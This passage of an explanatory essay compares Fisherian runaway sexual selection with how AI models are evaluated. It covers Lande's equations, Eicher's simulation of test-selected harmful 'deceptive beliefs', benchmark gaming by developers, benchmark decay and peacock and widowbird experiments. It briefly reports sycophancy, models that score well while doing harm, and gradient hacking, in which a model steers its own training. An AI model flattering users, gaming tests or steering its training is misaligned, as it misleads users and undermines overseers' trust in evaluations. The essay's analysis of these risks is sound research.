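where *a* measures how strongly a preference affects whom a female mates with, and *w* is large if long tails do little harm. In each generation the average tail changes by ½*G* × *F* and the average preference by ½*C* × *F*. *G* is the genetic variation in tail length. *C*, the genetic covariance, measures how far genes for long tails and genes for preferring them occur in the same animals. The halves are there because only males have the tail and only females have the preference.

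Nothing in these equations acts on the preference directly, so it changes only because its genes are inherited along with those for the tail. Both stop changing when *F* is zero, which happens at every combination of tail and preference where *y* = *z*/(*a* × *w*). Biologists call these combinations a line of equilibria. No force pulls a population back to a particular point on the line, so it can drift along the line by chance, and two isolated populations of the same species may end up with quite different tails.

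A population approaches the line if *C*/*G* is less than 1/(*a* × *w*) and moves away from it if *C*/*G* is greater. Suppose that *a* = 1, *w* = 10 and *G* = 1, so the dividing value of *C* is 0.1, and that a population starts with tails of the best length for survival and a preference of 1. Long tails are equally harmful in the three cases that follow. If *C* is 0, the preference stays at 1 and tails grow until they are 10 units too long. If *C* is 0.05, the preference rises as tails grow, but the pressure *F* shrinks by 2.5% in each generation, and the population settles with tails 20 units too long and a preference of 2. If *C* is 0.2, the pressure grows by 5% in each generation, doubling about every 14 generations, and the population never settles.

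Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, reviewed the models that followed Lande's and found that every kind allowed runaway. But they thought populations in nature might more often settle down, because runaway needs more extreme genetic values. In the computer simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Lande's condition for runaway was never met under one of the mating rules. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* derives similar lines of equilibria for signals between rival males, so the mathematics also applies beyond females choosing males.

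In Lande's model, as tails grow towards the length that females prefer, the genes for stronger preferences spread with them and the preferred length rises. If it rises faster than the tails grow, the gap widens, as in the example where *C* is 0.2. A commenter on the forum post *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* objected that the feedback ought to be negative. The commenter reasoned that if most females want tails of some moderate length, a female should want sons with tails of that length too, and the harm that tails do gives her a reason to choose a mate with a slightly shorter tail. This would be right if females worked out which mate was best given what other females want, but in Lande's model they don't.

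### When choosing has a cost

Lande and Kirkpatrick both assumed that being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or fertility. Kuijper and colleagues show that if it does, even slightly, the line of equilibria in both models collapses to a single point. The display and the preference both vanish in Kirkpatrick's model, while in Lande's they return to the values that are best for survival.

On the line, the pressure *F* on tail length is zero, so nothing pushes the preference up. If choosy females spend time comparing males instead of eating, they have slightly fewer surviving offspring, and the preference weakens. Tails are then too long for the weaker preference, so they become shorter. This repeats, and the population moves down the line until both the preference and the long tails are gone.

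Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee proposed in 1991 that biased mutation can maintain females' preference even when selection acts against choosiness. Random mutations are more likely to spoil an elaborate tail than to improve it, so females' choices must continually offset mutation to maintain the average tail length. Suppose that mutation shortens the average tail by 0.01 units in each generation. With *C* = 0.05 as before, the matings that restore this length also raise the preference by 0.0005. If selection against choosiness lowers the preference by 0.05% of its value in each generation, the two effects cancel when the preference is 1. If that selection is twice as strong, they cancel at 0.5. Without the biased mutations, the preference goes to zero.

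An arbitrary taste is much harder to sustain when it reduces the chooser's fitness, but runaway is still possible. Ponkshe and Endler cite a model from 2000 in which runaway continues even under strong selection against the preference. Mead and Arnold also describe models in which displays and preferences go through endless cycles of growth and decline.

### Whether arbitrary displays should be the default assumption

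The ornithologist Richard Prum argues that biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as the null model of mate choice, the account they accept until evidence contradicts it. As Davis and Arnocky explain, the model needs only heritable variation in a display and in the preference for it, and the non-random mating that follows. Explanations based on health or good genes need all of this plus additional selection on the preference. Prum compares the model to the Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, the rule that gene frequencies stay constant unless something such as selection changes them. Geneticists use that rule as a baseline without believing that it holds everywhere.

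Prum thinks too many researchers assume that an attractive trait must indicate something useful, and then look for what it indicates. Starting from the null model puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a display is informative.

Prum's critics object that Fisher's process is itself a causal theory with demanding requirements. The preference has to be heritable, it has to be for the trait in question, and the genes for the preference and the trait have to occur together. A meta-analysis found little evidence of such genetic correlations, although most of the studies were too small to detect them. Critics also complain that he passes over other explanations, such as animals learning their preferences from one another.

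Davis and Arnocky answer in part that a null model differs from a null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is the claim that two things are unrelated, while a null model is the simplest adequate account of a pattern. Researchers compare the null model with one that includes an additional process.

The distinction is useful outside biology. Suppose an analyst can use length and tone alone to predict which of two chatbot answers voters will pick. The null model is that length and tone account for the votes. The analyst then adds the correctness of each answer to the model and checks whether the predictions improve. If they do, the votes carry some information about correctness, even if tone matters more.

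The critics are right that Fisher's process needs evidence of its own. A study that doesn't show that a display predicts quality doesn't establish that the display and the taste for it grew together, since the study may have been too small or the taste may have some other source. Prum's advice is still sound for buyers, who lose little by not trusting a display until someone has shown that it predicts what they need. It is less safe for regulators, because a test that looks arbitrary may still correctly indicate danger.

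### Why taste and quality can work together

Mead and Arnold call it misleading to present runaway and good genes as competing explanations, as biologists often do. If females choose males by a display that reflects good genes, the genes for the display and the preference will still come to occur together, so Fisher's process operates too. The open question is how much good genes add. In *The sexual selection continuum* (2002), Hanna Kokko and co-authors treat the two as ends of a single continuum.

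Mead and Arnold also report an argument that the contribution of good genes is usually small, because it depends on a long causal chain from the preference to the display to overall fitness, and one weak link weakens the whole chain. The same applies to rankings of AI systems. If votes have a correlation of 0.6 with general ability, and general ability has a correlation of 0.6 with performance at a buyer's particular job, then votes have a correlation of only 0.36 with performance at that job, assuming the two are related only through general ability.

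A display can move along the continuum in either direction. If evaluators learn to like a display and developers copy it until incapable systems produce it almost as often as capable ones, it loses its value as evidence, as the coached demo did, although evaluators may like it more than ever. An arbitrary display can also become informative if it becomes difficult to produce. Davis and Arnocky point out that only males in good condition may be able to grow the most extravagant versions of a trait that runaway selection favours.

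### What AI would need for a parallel

For AI displays to run away as Fisher described, three things would have to happen:

- Developers copy winning displays into their next models.
- The output of earlier models shapes what evaluators like.
- The display and the taste for it go together, so that whatever spreads one also spreads the other.

A developer can copy from an old model by building a new one from it, reusing its training data or borrowing its design. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats these as forms of inheritance and observes that high-scoring models are used more and therefore have more descendants.

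If developers copy winning displays but evaluators' tastes stay fixed, the display grows only until it matches what evaluators want. Suppose answers average 200 words and raters prefer 300. Developers lengthen their answers to 300 words and stop. If raters instead get used to what they read, so that every 100 words added to the average answer raises their preferred length by 50, answers settle at 400 words. If every 100 words raises the preferred length by 120, the gap between actual and preferred length widens as answers get longer. This is Lande's condition in another form, and only the harm of long answers stops the growth.

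The closest counterpart to genes occurring together is probably a judge model that descends from the same parent model as the models it grades. Their shared training could give the graded models a habit, such as setting out answers under headings, and give the judge a liking for it. If the judge's grades then guide the training of the next model, and that model becomes the next judge, the habit and the liking pass down together. Human voters don't share this descent, so their tastes could follow the models only through exposure. Experiments are needed to measure how far the tastes of raters and judge models actually shift.

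### Where the analogy fails

Evolution depends on useful variations appearing, but a developer can find out what raters reward and train a model to produce it, without needing a correlation between display and taste. Displays could therefore grow much faster in AI models than in animals. Unlike animals, developers can also notice that a display has become useless and remove it in the next version.

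Human tastes for AI output are not inherited in the sense that Lande's equations require. A company can change its purchasing criteria in an afternoon, and a tester can give raters a new rubric. There is also no fixed quantity corresponding to *C*, so nobody can calculate from these equations whether a particular style of answer will run away. The theoretical models show that a display can win without merit, and under which assumptions, but not how often this happens in AI.

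A buyer also suffers from a bad choice, as when a hospital buys a system because its demo was charming and then has to live with the errors. In the biological models, this kind of harm to the chooser eliminates an arbitrary preference unless something keeps renewing it. But a visitor who votes for the worse of two answers in an arena loses almost nothing, and a judge model loses nothing. Lande's assumption that choosers lose nothing by their choices therefore fits voters and judge models better than it fits firms that use a system every day. If those firms choose from rankings that voters and judge models produce, they may be relying on the tastes of evaluators who lose little or nothing by choosing badly.

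The cost also has to be visible to the person who chooses. The forum post mentioned above suggests that runaway starts because survival gives natural selection slow and sparse feedback, while a tail is easy to see. The post concludes that runaway is not an example of gradient hacking, the idea that an AI model might steer its own training to protect its goals, because no agent directs runaway. It still advises AI developers to penalize real failures more strongly than they reward the display, and not to assume that a trait is useful merely because it is common.

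### Does consumer choice keep AI displays honest?

The economist Tyler Cowen took a reassuring view in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026). He starts with women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. Such a man may be bad for the woman who chooses him, but if her sons take after him, her genes may spread more widely, so the preference survives. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI, where a consumer who liked one model will buy its successor, giving the company more money to produce what sells. He argues that this rewards usefulness, but concedes that it also rewards sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

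Cowen worries most about military buyers, who he thinks value obedience to an extreme degree. He attributes the danger to the people giving the orders rather than to the models, and suggests that a large consumer market might be a useful counterweight. Overall, he considers the selection pressures on AI models relatively benign.

His argument is strong where consumers can judge the results. A bad choice hurts them, and they gain nothing when other people like the same model, so an arbitrary taste should fade. But some evaluators gain from other people's tastes. An investor who funds a model because customers will like its manner can profit even if the model serves them badly, much as a female in Fisher's account benefits from having attractive sons. Cowen himself observes that one person's choice of model can influence others and help finance the infrastructure around it. His concession about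 sycophancy is also significant, since users may prefer flattery precisely when they can't tell that an answer is wrong.

Eicher's simulation is less reassuring, though it does not mention Cowen. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that influence what it does. Each belief has a score for how well it performs on a test and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in use. Models with higher average test scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything in the model intends to deceive.

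When scores and true values were unrelated, about a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start. After selection, the average share was 34.7%, because selection removes beliefs that score badly, whether or not they are harmful. When scores and true values were perfectly correlated, the share fell to zero. The average final test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations, while true value ranged from about zero to 0.398, so somebody who saw only the scores could not have told a population of useful models from a useless one.

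Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. When only 10% came from the deceptive group, 31.8% of the final beliefs were classed as deceptive. The two figures measure different things, because the final count includes any belief that scores well and has a negative value, and some of those may come from the neutral group.

When beliefs could also mutate between generations, stronger selection raised test scores, but true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083. Making the test better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value on its own. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Because Eicher did not test pairs of these changes, it is unclear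 whether all three are necessary.

The simulation does not refute Cowen, because it leaves out the buyers his argument relies on. Harm in use affects a model's success only through the test, and customers never leave. Eicher lists severe penalties for harmful beliefs among the extensions still to try. The process also differs from Fisher's, because the tester's taste does not change with the models' output. Cowen's conclusion depends on a high correlation in consumer markets between what wins and what helps, and Eicher's results show how little a test score reveals when that correlation is low. The correlation probably differs between products, since people can see for themselves whether a spreadsheet formula works, but few patients can check a diagnosis.

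## Theory: developers who train for the test

In Fisher's process, the taste for a display changes along with the display, whereas many AI benchmarks have a fixed scoring rule that developers adapt to. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar wording of the law and applies it to benchmarks. A score is valid only while it correlates with the ability that the test was designed to detect. That correlation weakens if developers train on the test questions, report results selectively or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

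We cannot tell from the law which measures will fail, or how badly. People who practise for a driving test mostly become better drivers, so the test can remain a good measure even though every learner practises for it. We need a model of who gains from training for the test, and by how much.

### Why higher stakes can blur a score

Spence assumed that a signal is always easier for able senders to produce, so a high enough bar can separate them from the rest. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops this assumption and lets senders differ in two ways. One is the sender's natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging. For a developer, this is the score its model would get without special preparation. The other is gaming ability, which is how easily the sender can raise its score above that level and can include a willingness to cheat. An evaluator who sees only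 the score cannot tell how much each contributed.

Suppose two models would score 70 and 60 without preparation, and preparing for the test adds points without making a model more useful. In an example from Frankel and Kartik's (2020) slides on a related paper, adding *p* points costs a developer *p*²/*γ*, where *γ* is its gaming ability. The developer earns *s*, the stakes, for each point by which buyers raise their estimate of the model. If buyers take scores at face value, a developer does best by adding *sγ*/2 points.

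Suppose the better model's developer has a gaming ability of 1 and the other developer has a gaming ability of 3. When *s* is 2, gaming adds 1 point to the better model's score and 3 points to the worse model's, so they score 71 and 63. When *s* is 6, they score 73 and 69. When *s* is 10, both score 75, and at higher stakes the worse model scores higher.

Buyers who know about the padding will discount scores, so developers gain less from padding and do less of it. But buyers still lose information, because they can't tell whether a particular 75 came from a good model or from heavy preparation. Frankel and Kartik show under fairly general assumptions that when the stakes are higher, buyers learn less about developers' natural actions, meaning what they would do without an incentive to impress buyers, and more about their ability to game the test.

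Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated across many developers, both have a standard deviation of 1, and buyers discount scores correctly. Quality then accounts for 68% of the variation in scores if *s* is 2, but only 40% if *s* is 6.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing senders' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Developers might have little reason to game a benchmark that only researchers read. Once investors also use the scores, developers gain more by gaming the benchmark, and the researchers learn less from it.

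The result depends on developers differing in gaming ability. If all were equally good at it, they would add the same number of points and the gaps between models would not change. Gaming also does less damage if the teams with the best models are the best at gaming. "Quality" in this theory is only the score a model would get without preparation, which may be a poor guide to how the model will do in a buyer's own work.

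### Giving the score less weight

In the related paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight an evaluator should give to a score that senders can manipulate. Their starting point is a naive evaluator, who studies data from before anyone gamed the test. With the same numbers as above and *s* at 2, that data would show one extra point of quality for every extra point of score. If the evaluator turns this into a rule, developers respond to it. Even after subtracting the average padding, the evaluator then makes errors as large, on average, as if it had ignored the scores. (The errors here are squared before averaging.)

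An evaluator that keeps re-estimating the rule from new data will end up raising its estimate by 0.68 points for each extra point of score, which reduces its error to 32% of what it would be without any scores. Frankel and Kartik prove that it could do better by committing in advance to a smaller weight. The best weight in this case is 0.59, which reduces the error to 29%. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the evaluator's use of the data only slightly worse, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably better.

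The commitment is hard to keep. Once developers game less, the data would justify a weight of 0.74, and the evaluator has to keep using a smaller one. Competition makes this harder. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a single bank that gave credit scores too little weight would lose out to its rivals. They suggest that a government, or collusion among the banks, could bring about the smaller weight. A buyer of AI systems is probably in the same position, since one firm that gives a leaderboard less weight hardly changes what developers gain by climbing it.

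The case for reducing the weight also assumes that gaming produces nothing useful. If preparing for the test improves the model, as practice improves learner drivers, evaluators should give the score more weight than this calculation implies.

### How a benchmark wears out

Frankel and Kartik's senders manipulate a measure that doesn't change with age. Esposito and Zhang describe benchmarks that lose their value over time, partly because developers optimise for them and partly because AI models improve. In their formula for a score, which also allows for a systematic bias, the random error grows as the benchmark's validity, *B*, falls. They calculate *B* by adding up how well each question distinguishes the strongest current models from one another:

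*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *d* is the question's discriminating power, *θ* its difficulty, *c* the ability of the strongest models and *z* its exposure, which runs from 0 for a fresh question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability are equal.

Questions near the limit of what models can do are the most useful for comparing them, because very easy and very hard questions give every model nearly the same result. For example, if one model is slightly better than another, it might pass 99 of 100 easy questions while the other passes 98. On 100 questions far beyond both models, they might pass 2 and 1. On 100 questions near the limit of their ability, they might pass 60 and 40. As models improve, a benchmark can therefore go from too hard to be informative, to informative, to too easy. Esposito and Zhang cite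 the language benchmark SuperGLUE, on which models exceeded human performance within 18 months of its introduction.

If every model has seen a question, they can all pass by recalling the answer, so the question doesn't distinguish between them. If only some have seen it, the question separates those models from the rest, and an evaluator could mistake this for a difference in ability. Esposito and Zhang include this second effect in the bias. They expect easy questions to leak more often than hard ones, because specialists write hard questions in controlled settings and share them less widely.

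Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted questions, and each adds 1 to *B* if it is near the limit of current models' ability and 0 otherwise. Forty are near the limit, so *B* is 40. If a new generation of models leaves only 10 of them near the limit, *B* falls to 10 and the random error becomes four times as large. If those 10 are also half exposed, the error doubles again.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size depends on the formula Esposito and Zhang chose. If the questions were independent draws, having a quarter as many useful ones would only double the random error.

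### Why too few people write good questions

A benchmark can recover if someone keeps adding new questions, but Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of doing so rises as models improve. A useful question has to be about as hard as the best models can manage, and few experts can write questions that hard with checkable answers. In their view, thousands of less expert writers would mostly add questions that are too easy.

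The producer also receives only part of the benchmark's value, since regulators and buyers can use a published score without paying. Suppose each new question is worth $1,000 in total to everyone who relies on the benchmark, and the cost of writing one rises steadily from $10 for the first to $1,000 for the hundredth. All 100 are worth writing. A producer who receives 30% of the value earns $300 per question and stops after the 30th.

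Companies whose models do badly on a benchmark have another reason to interfere with it. In an extension of the theoretical model, a company can influence which questions the benchmark includes to favour its own strengths. Its incentive to do so grows with the stakes attached to the score, so high stakes can distort the test as well as the preparation for it.

Esposito and Zhang do not estimate the validity or exposure of any real benchmark, or the share of its value that a producer captures, and they list most of these as open questions. They assume the direction of each effect, and from those assumptions they conclude that secrecy about questions and openness about procedures both help.

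Their only data are on the pay of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through one platform, micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This is consistent with a shortage of people who can do the hardest work, but it does not show that their work produces better benchmark questions. Pay on a single platform may also reflect that platform's customers and hiring policies.

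### A simulated market

Dave and colleagues at Stanford and the University of British Columbia built a simulation to study how developers, customers, funders and regulators react to one another. It has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Language models play the developers' strategy teams, the funders' investment committees and the regulator, while consumers and the media follow fixed rules. In a second version, all of them follow fixed rules.

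Each simulated AI model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic skill (carrying out tasks independently). A benchmark's score is a weighted mix of these abilities plus random error, and the published figure is the model's best result so far. Developers start with a rough idea of the weights and refine it by comparing expected and actual scores. They then divide their budgets between research, safety and product work.

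Dave and colleagues start with 4 benchmarks and add 9 more during the run. Together, these give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers do. They give too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety later. A developer who aims for high scores will therefore build a model with the wrong strengths for its customers, even without training on any test questions. Dave and colleagues measure the mismatch as the gap between a model's published score on a benchmark and consumers' satisfaction with that model, giving more weight to consumers whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests.

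With all 13 benchmarks private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on 3: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs where language models made the decisions. When fixed rules made the decisions instead, the gap moved in the same direction as it had with language models on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

In this simulation, a private test can widen the gap between a model's score and consumers' satisfaction because it gives the six abilities different weights from its public version. Suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 0.8 and a knowledge ability of 0.5. On a clinical benchmark that gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, it scores 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the model scores 0.65 without having improved. If consumers' satisfaction is 0.55 in both cases, the gap grows from 0.055 to 0.1.

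On a benchmark with the weights reversed, the same model scores 0.695 in public and 0.65 in private, so the gap shrinks from 0.145 to 0.1. Making a test private therefore reduces score inflation when it shifts credit away from what developers are best at, and increases inflation when it shifts credit towards their strengths. In the simulation, developers were stronger in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole gave reasoning more weight, so making Clinical Reasoning private inflated their scores on it further.

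This finding is narrower than "private tests sometimes backfire", because the difference in weights combines the effects of leaked questions, training for a type of task, and the testers' choice of difficult private questions. In another set of runs, Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and only made the tests private. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, so secrecy alone had no consistent effect. In the runs with fixed rules, more than 90% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. Developers hardly changed what they built, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether secrecy stops them from gaming a test.

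It is better suited to finding when a result holds. When Dave and colleagues applied both sets of weights to the developers' starting abilities, they got the direction of change wrong on three benchmarks. The pattern appears only after developers have spent several rounds investing in what the benchmarks reward. When the simulation began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. These results give testers a reason to check whether the private questions in real benchmarks depend on different abilities from the public ones. Dave and colleagues haven't checked this in any real benchmark.

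Their results also depend on how they defined satisfaction. They chose the weights themselves and did not check them against real users' preferences. For consumers who care mainly about safety, 4 of the 13 benchmarks would switch between narrowing and widening. Real developers may also follow benchmarks less uniformly. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that some have kept distinct strengths even as the top of the rankings has become more crowded.

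### Secrecy, new questions or lower stakes

Esposito and Zhang want testers to keep current questions secret and to be open about everything else, including who governs the benchmark, how they select question writers and when they retire old questions. In their model, a benchmark loses a fraction of its validity each period, and new questions add some back. If it loses a quarter each time and gains 10 units, its validity settles at 40. If publishing the questions raises the loss to half, validity settles at only 20 with the same effort.

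Under Frankel and Kartik's formula, secrecy also helps if it makes gaming harder. In the earlier example, reducing the score's weight by the best amount lowered the evaluator's error from 32% to 29%. If secrecy instead halved the points that developers gain from a given incentive to game, the error would fall to 15%, and no one would have to commit to underusing the score.

Keeping test questions secret can't prevent all gaming, however. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a closed benchmark delays overfitting to the questions, but outsiders can no longer examine them to understand why a score changed. Developers can still try many versions in private and disclose the best result, or optimise for the type of task without seeing the questions.

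Some testers publish one part of a benchmark and hide another. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, has 500 secret questions and 498 published ones chosen in the same way. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably trained on them. In *GIM* (2026), the public and private parts ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence against memorised answers, but the comparison can't detect training for the type of question, which would raise both scores equally.

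Replacing questions helps with leaks and also with questions that have become too easy, which secrecy cannot fix. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, has a new public release twice a year and a smaller private leaderboard that is updated monthly to detect contamination early. But an AI developer who has learned to do well on one type of question will also do well on new questions of that type. Esposito and Zhang also expect each replacement to cost more than the last.

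Lowering the stakes of a test reduces every form of gaming, including training for the type of question, but it means ignoring some real information. Evaluators could do this by relying more on how systems perform for customers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems that improved themselves only against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because the evidence needed to improve at most tasks comes from using the systems in the economy. Reed admits that parts of his argument are guesses. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, relying more on customers' results would help evaluators only if developers find those results harder to manipulate than test scores.

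Testers could also accept that developers will train for the test, and choose questions that make this training worthwhile. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models how to select and weight questions given that laboratories will respond to them, and uses workers' preferences about which tasks AI should affect to estimate the value of progress on different questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark's datasets as voters in an election and calculates how many a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. Testers could use this calculation to choose a collection of datasets that is harder to rig.

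If developers gain mostly from having seen particular questions, keeping questions secret and replacing them should work well. If they gain mostly from training for a type of question, evaluators have more reason to lower the stakes or choose tests worth training for. The total gain may also be small, since a statistical check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report. None of the models in this section estimates the size of either gain.

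## Evidence from animals: telling informative displays from arbitrary ones

To tell whether an animal's display reveals quality or is merely attractive, biologists need experiments whose results would differ between the two cases. They have mainly altered the display, altered the animal that bears it, compared offspring, and bred animals for stronger or weaker displays.

### Altering the display

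Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long, while females have short ones. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, altered the tails of wild males in Kenya to test whether tail length affects female choice. According to *Sexual Selection* (Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye, 1988, Stanford University), he caught nine matched groups of four males. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 15 cm and glued the feathers onto a second male, which lengthened the second male's tail by about 25 cm. He cut the third male's tail and glued it back together, in case the operation itself mattered, and gave the fourth only leg rings. He then counted the nests with eggs or young in each male's territory.

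The groups had done about equally well before the operation. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and males with shortened tails the fewest. Those with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did, which suggests that the long tail is not mainly for keeping rivals away.

Andersson assigned the tails at random, so the males with lengthened tails were on average no healthier than the rest. Females still preferred them, which means they were responding to the tail itself. But the experiment can't show whether natural tail length indicates good health, because random assignment removed any link between the two. Females would have preferred the lengthened tails either way.

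Andersson acknowledged this in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, and added that he had no DNA tests to confirm which male had fathered the young in each territory. Ehrlich and his co-authors suspected that long tails indicate good genes, but they could not rule out that females first used tail length to recognise males of their own species and that the preference remained.

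The size of the alteration matters too. *Is the peacock merely beautiful or also honest?* (Gadagkar, 2003) describes an experiment in which Marion Petrie and Tim Halliday cut 20 eyespots from the trains of 11 peacocks and only handled 11 others. The altered males mated much less than in the previous season. *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely* (Dakin and Montgomerie, 2011) confirmed the effect but found that males seldom lose that many eyespots naturally. Adult peacocks have at most about 165 to 170, and most differences between males come from broken or lost feathers. Peahens may therefore reject a badly damaged train but ignore small differences between ordinary ones.

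Liu, Siefferman and Hill (2007) favour altering a bird's colour only within its natural range. They cite an experiment in which researchers changed the colour of male blue grosbeaks' plumage to the extremes found in the wild, and females' choices did not differ significantly from chance.

### Altering the bearer

Researchers can also change an animal's condition instead of its display, for instance by feeding some males a poorer diet or adding eggs to a nest so that the parents have to work harder. If the display becomes duller or smaller, it depends on the animal's condition. If it doesn't change, a chooser probably can't learn much from it about the animal's recent condition, though it might still reflect the animal's genes or the conditions it grew up in.

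Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind with studies of natural differences between animals in *Synthesis of nature's extravaganza*. Across species, individuals in better condition had more conspicuous displays. Behaviour such as singing can change quickly, so it should track an animal's current condition more closely than colour or body shape does.

The peacock evidence is less direct because the researchers compared birds without altering them. Petrie and her colleagues examined 17 peacocks that a park had culled, and those with longer, heavier trains had more fat for their body weight. Gadagkar reports that in Petrie's work on immune responses, males with longer trains had stronger responses, while males with larger eyespots had weaker ones. Two features of the same train may therefore be opposite indicators of a male's immune response.

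Altering an animal's condition can show that its display responds to condition. It cannot show what keeps the display honest, whether females pay attention to it, or whether their young benefit, since a father does not pass on his good diet through his genes. Penn and Számadó complain that researchers have mostly measured the absolute cost of displays, and that very few have tested Grafen's requirement about how the cost differs between males.

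Such a test would need both manipulations at once. Suppose a researcher lengthens the tails of well-fed and hungry males by the same amount, which raises every male's mating success by 20%. Survival falls from 80% to 76% among the well-fed males and from 60% to 45% among the hungry ones. Mating success multiplied by survival then rises 14% for the well-fed males and falls 10% for the hungry ones. Only the well-fed males would do better with the longer tail, so a long tail would be good evidence of being well fed.

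### Comparing the offspring

Peacocks give peahens no territory and no help with chicks, so any benefit to a peahen from choosing well probably comes through her chicks' genes. Petrie (1994), in *Improved growth and survival of offspring of peacocks with more elaborate trains*, tested for such a benefit at Whipsnade Park in England. She put eight males in separate pens with four randomly chosen peahens each and hatched the eggs in incubators. She weighed the chicks at 84 days and later released the young birds into the park. The offspring of males with larger eyespots were heavier, and more of them were alive after two years.

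Random pairing matters because healthier females might otherwise end up with the showier males, and their chicks would do better because of their mothers. Rearing the chicks alike removes differences in parental care and food. But a peahen may put more resources into her eggs after mating with an attractive male, so the chicks of showy fathers could still get a better start. Artificial insemination would remove this possibility, because the female would never see the father.

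The experiment involved 32 females but only eight fathers. With eight data points, a correlation has to be about 0.71 or higher to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is weaker than that, a study of this size will usually fail to detect it, and will overestimate it when it does detect it.

Petrie also had some evidence on the survival of the fathers' generation. Foxes killed five peacocks in the park, four from the 11 males that had not mated in the previous season and one from the 22 that had. Five deaths are too few to settle anything, but they don't support the idea that the males peahens prefer are worse at surviving.

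### Do peahens prefer elaborate trains?

The breeding experiment tests only whether trains are informative. Evidence that peahens use them came from a 1991 study by Petrie, Halliday and Carolyn Sanders, who watched 10 males and saw 33 matings, 12 of them by a single male. Differences in eyespot number accounted for more than half the variation in mating success. The team followed 11 females from their arrival until they mated, and 10 of them chose the male with the most eyespots among those they had visited.

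For *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains* (2008), Takahashi and colleagues watched a population in Japan for seven years and found no preference among peahens for males with more eyespots or with longer or more symmetrical trains. They suggested that the train might be a leftover from earlier sexual selection. According to Simmons, Petrie and others replied that the density of eyespots might matter instead of their number. Some critics also thought the Japanese birds might vary too little in eyespot number for a preference to show.

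Dakin reviewed the dispute in *furious about eyespots*, a 2011 post on Carleton University's website. She considered the Japanese study fairly convincing and its population, at 70 to 100 birds, comparable in size to those in earlier studies. She had also found that males' natural eyespot numbers did not predict their mating success in North America, even though cutting off eyespots reduced it. Her explanation was that peahens reject males whose eyespot count falls below a low threshold but do not use the number to choose among the rest. By her account, a correlation appeared in the British and French populations because they included more males below the threshold, while nearly every male in Japan and North America was above it.

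In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Petrie et al. 1991*, Petrie gave another reason why a real preference might not show up as a correlation. A peahen compares only the males she visits. If she visits males with 140, 145 and 150 eyespots, the male with 150 will win, although he might have lost in another part of the park. Petrie also noted that the Japanese team's data showed a positive but not statistically significant correlation.

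Even if Takahashi's team was right about the preference, the offspring of males with large eyespots could still have grown and survived better. The train would then carry information that females don't use. Female widowbirds clearly use the male's tail when choosing mates, but nobody has shown that the tail is informative.

### Breeding the display up and down

Fisher's process requires genes for a display and genes for preferring it to occur together. Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, tested this in a fly whose eyes sit on stalks that are especially long in males. For 13 generations they bred some lines for a wide eye span, relative to body size, and others for a narrow one. When females then chose between males, those from the wide-eyed lines and from an unselected population preferred wide eye spans, but those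 from the narrow-eyed lines preferred narrow ones.

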